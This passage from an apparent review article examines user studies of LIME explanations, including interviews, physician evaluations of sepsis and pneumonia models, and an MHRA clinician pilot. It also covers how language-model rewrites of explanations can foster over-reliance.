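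The census data may also have suited LIME. The researchers filled in missing values with a method meant for categories, which suggests that the network received every column as a set of categories. If so, neither the network nor the surrogate could distinguish two people in the same category. The invented diabetes classifier is harder to predict from LIME's output because it treats BMIs of 29 and 31 differently, while LIME puts them in the same interval.

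Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. The ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating for tabular data but hardly improved participants' accuracy. For individual answers, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so there may have been no relationship.

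### People new to LIME

Dieber and Kirrane interviewed six people who had never used explanation software. All were academics or working towards a degree, and three knew something about machine learning. After a short introduction to rain prediction, the participants looked at LIME's three-panel output without being told how to read it.

All six participants had trouble with the centre panel, where the numbers didn't seem to add up. When the interviewer asked why the model had made its prediction, only one person said that the numbers in the centre panel determine the classification, which the researchers considered the correct answer.

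This answer is wrong because those numbers come from the surrogate, not the classifier. The researchers also wrongly accepted the answer that the numbers are probabilities. The one-in-six result therefore shows that newcomers found the chart confusing, but it doesn't show that anyone understood it.

The interviewer then explained each panel and the R² value, and showed the participants a second chart. On average, participants' ratings of their own ability to interpret the output rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10. However, four of them still didn't know where the probabilities in the left panel came from, and nobody tested whether the rest could use the chart correctly. Their confidence may have risen more than their understanding, especially since the researchers who explained the output had misread the numbers.

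The R² value helped four participants, who noticed that it was low and therefore doubted the explanation. Readers of LIME's standard output don't get this warning. Five of the six participants still found the centre panel hard to interpret, and five wanted a legend, titles or a short explanation in the output itself.

### Doctors judging the explanations

In *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) asked physicians to assess a random forest that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians ranked the most important features before seeing LIME's list, so the list couldn't influence their ranking.

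*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the physicians agreed with the model in 87% of cases. In 69% of cases, LIME's list shared at least two features with the physicians' own list. 78% of the physicians were satisfied with the explanations and 68% had a positive attitude towards them, but inconsistencies in LIME's output limited their trust.

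It is hard to tell from this overlap whether LIME described the forest well. The physicians would disagree with the list if the forest relied on an odd feature and LIME correctly reported it, and they would agree with the list if LIME wrongly reported the features they expect.

*Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes* (Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues, 2019) dealt with part of this problem by including fabricated explanations. The study used LIME to explain a logistic regression model that predicted death or severe complications in patients with pneumonia. Clinical experts chose the cut points for the measurements, so the labels had more medical meaning than LIME's default quartiles.

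Three physicians reviewed 40 patients and marked whether they agreed with each of the six features in every explanation. In ten of the explanations, the researchers had replaced the names and values of the six most important features with those of the six least important, but left the bars unchanged. The physicians knew that some explanations were fabricated, but not which ones. A majority of them agreed with this share of the features:

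| Patient's outcome | Real explanations | Fabricated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Death or severe complications | 81% | 27% |
| Neither | 76% | 77% |
| All patients | 78% | 52% |

Tajgardoon and colleagues conclude from the last row that physicians can distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones. The other two rows show that the physicians did this only for patients who had bad outcomes. For patients who recovered without severe complications, they accepted fabricated features as readily as real ones.

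A likely reason is that most of these patients' values were normal, and a normal value is a believable reason for a low risk whether or not the model uses it. Each figure for fabricated explanations comes from only five patients, but the gap between 27% and 77% is large.

The physicians also noticed that headache appeared in all 30 real explanations, even though standard scores for pneumonia severity don't include it. Excluding headache raises their agreement with the real explanations from 78% to 93%, so it accounted for most of the disagreement. The researchers suspect that the link between headache and complications was specific to their Pittsburgh data, which would matter to a hospital elsewhere that was considering the model.

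All 40 predictions were correct and confident, and the physicians knew what had happened to each patient. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation would have helped them recognise a wrong prediction.

### The UK regulator's working group

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of a group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought together. In four workshops, the group discussed right and wrong predictions from models that sorted patients into high and low risk of a heart attack. The data described 10,000 synthetic patients, based on anonymised records from general practice.

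In one case, a neural network put a low-risk patient in the high-risk group with 97% confidence. LIME's explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and a weight above 91.80 kilograms. The working group considered these reasons clinically valid, and the network was also 97% confident about a patient it correctly put in the high-risk group, so neither the reasons nor the confidence revealed the mistake.

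The data scientists found LIME's charts simple, but the clinicians said it would take too long in a busy clinic to work out how several features combined to make a patient high-risk. But interviews reported in *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) suggest that clinicians may not believe importance scores because they are so simple.

The researchers then ran a pilot study with eight practising clinicians from outside the group. After a short briefing on how to read the output, each clinician reviewed ten synthetic patients. For each patient, the clinicians first made their own diagnosis. They then saw the network's diagnosis, its confidence and the explanation, and could revise their own.

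At first, the majority of clinicians correctly identified all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. The network was right about eight of the ten. It disagreed with the majority on six patients, and the clinicians changed their diagnosis to match the network's for five of them. Four of these changes were apparently correct and one was wrong. By these counts, the majority went from six correct diagnoses to nine.

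The wrong change seems to have involved a high-risk patient whom the network classified as low-risk. LIME's explanation emphasised that this patient had no angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), irregular heartbeat or kidney disease. It had also emphasised the absence of angina or other heart disease for several patients who really were low-risk. Clinicians who had just found this kind of reason convincing and correct had little cause to reject it when it was wrong. The regulators saw the mistake as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

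The improvement from six to nine is encouraging, but LIME may not have caused it. The clinicians saw the diagnosis, the confidence and the explanation together, and no comparison group saw the diagnosis alone. All the clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, but that doesn't show the diagnoses were more accurate.

The choice of patients also made the network look better than it was. Four of its five high-risk predictions were correct among the ten patients, but only 43% were correct on the full data. Clinicians who followed it as readily in practice would therefore accept many more false alarms. A random forest trained on the same data was correct in 83% of its high-risk predictions and also found more of the high-risk patients. Using the forest would probably have helped patients more than explaining the network.

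### Other studies of clinical decisions

Larger studies of LIME with clinicians are scarce. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explanation methods in medicine, and most had fewer than 25 clinicians. Only two of the 31 evaluations used LIME on tables of patient data. One was the sepsis study, and in the other, Matthiesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed cardiologists about a model that predicted a dangerous heart rhythm. LIME's explanations made the clinicians more confident but didn't change their decisions.

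A thesis by Orlowska tested other explanation methods, with more worrying results. Clinicians decided whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital, with help from SHAP, a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a readable model of how the variables depend on one another). They followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only 50% were correct. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they also followed 72% of the wrong ones.

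Anchors has had less testing with doctors. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists compared it with SHAP and counterfactuals. They liked SHAP best but thought no method was enough by itself. They saw Anchors as a source of short cues for simple cases. These were opinions about a prototype, so they don't show which method leads to better decisions.

### Why the results differ

Suppose a doctor sees LIME's two main lines for the invented diabetes patient, +0.27 for glucose and −0.07 for BMI, next to the predicted risk of 0.70. The same doctor could get very different results on the three kinds of test:

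| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Do you agree that high glucose supports a high risk? | Yes, because it fits medical knowledge |
| What would the model predict if the BMI were 26? | A slightly higher risk, which is wrong because the classifier returns 0.10 |
| Does this patient have diabetes? | Depends on other evidence, such as a repeat blood test |

Doctors' agreement with an explanation mainly measures whether it matches what they already believe. Asking them to predict the model's answers tests whether they have learned how it behaves, including any mistakes it makes. To make better diagnoses, they also need to know when the model is wrong. LIME doesn't show this, so someone who can predict a bad model's answers perfectly could still harm patients by following them.

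How people feel about an explanation is also separate from how well they perform with it. In a 2024 study of neurological disorders by Gombolay and colleagues, summarised by Gambetti and colleagues, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. Counting how many people use explanations doesn't show whether they understand them either. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their work schedules, but the researchers didn't check whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

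The readers also differed in preparation. The students had training and extra numbers, the clinicians in the pilot study had a short briefing, and the six interviewees started with neither. Nobody in these studies read a LIME explanation as a patient, so it is still unknown how well patients understand the rule lines.

### Explanations rewritten by language models

Language models can turn LIME's charts into ordinary sentences. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes such a system for LIME and SHAP, tried on data about power faults and the energy use of buildings. The system collects the prediction, the most important features, the direction of their influence and quality measures for the explanation. A language model then writes five points from this information, including the main findings and any possible biases or limitations.

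For a medical table, such a system could fix many of the problems that make LIME hard to read. It could write "no previous stroke" instead of "stroke <= 0.00", add units, and state which class a positive number supports. It could also supply the short explanation that most of Dieber and Kirrane's interviewees asked for.

But clear sentences can hide problems in the numbers. For the invented patient, a language model might write:

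> The model estimates a 70% risk of diabetes, mainly because of high blood glucose. The patient's BMI slightly reduces the risk.

The second sentence is false, because the classifier would return a risk of only 10% if the BMI were 29. The rule line "27.00 < BMI <= 32.00: −0.07" is odd enough to make a careful reader wonder what LIME compared the interval with, but the sentence removes this clue. A language model might even add a medical reason for the minus sign that came from neither the classifier nor LIME, such as that the patient is only moderately overweight.

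If the local R² were included, readers could see that the surrogate fits badly, but they still wouldn't know that the sentence about BMI is wrong. A better approach is to let the language model query the classifier. Nanduri and colleagues mention TalkToModel, an earlier system that lets people ask questions about a model in ordinary language. If a reader asks such a system what would happen at a BMI of 29, it can run the classifier on the changed record and report the prediction instead of interpreting the coefficient.

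Doctors tend to like written explanations. In a 2025 experiment by Hur and colleagues, also in the Gambetti survey, 63 clinicians judged predictions of how much blood patients would need during chest surgery. They saw the prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were highest when the clinical explanation was included. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP results. Eleven said the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists gave only their opinions, so we can't tell from these results whether their trust was justified.

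The best evidence that fluent text can make people trust an AI too much comes from a study of medical images rather than tables. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to each judge an AI's suggestions for 80 chest X-rays. About 70% of the suggestions were correct. Participants saw some suggestions without an explanation and others with a written explanation, a heat map of the relevant areas, or both.

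Written explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and an explanation that experts had rated highly for accuracy misled participants into agreeing. An explanation can contain mostly true statements about a patient and still support a wrong diagnosis, as with the MHRA group's false positive.

A model trained on radiology reports wrote the text in this experiment, rather than one that rewrote LIME's output, so the effect may be larger or smaller for tables. Showing the heat map with the text reduced the over-reliance, and the combination was the most useful explanation tested. The closest equivalent for a table would be LIME's chart next to the written version, but the experiment doesn't show whether a chart of coefficients would have the same benefit.
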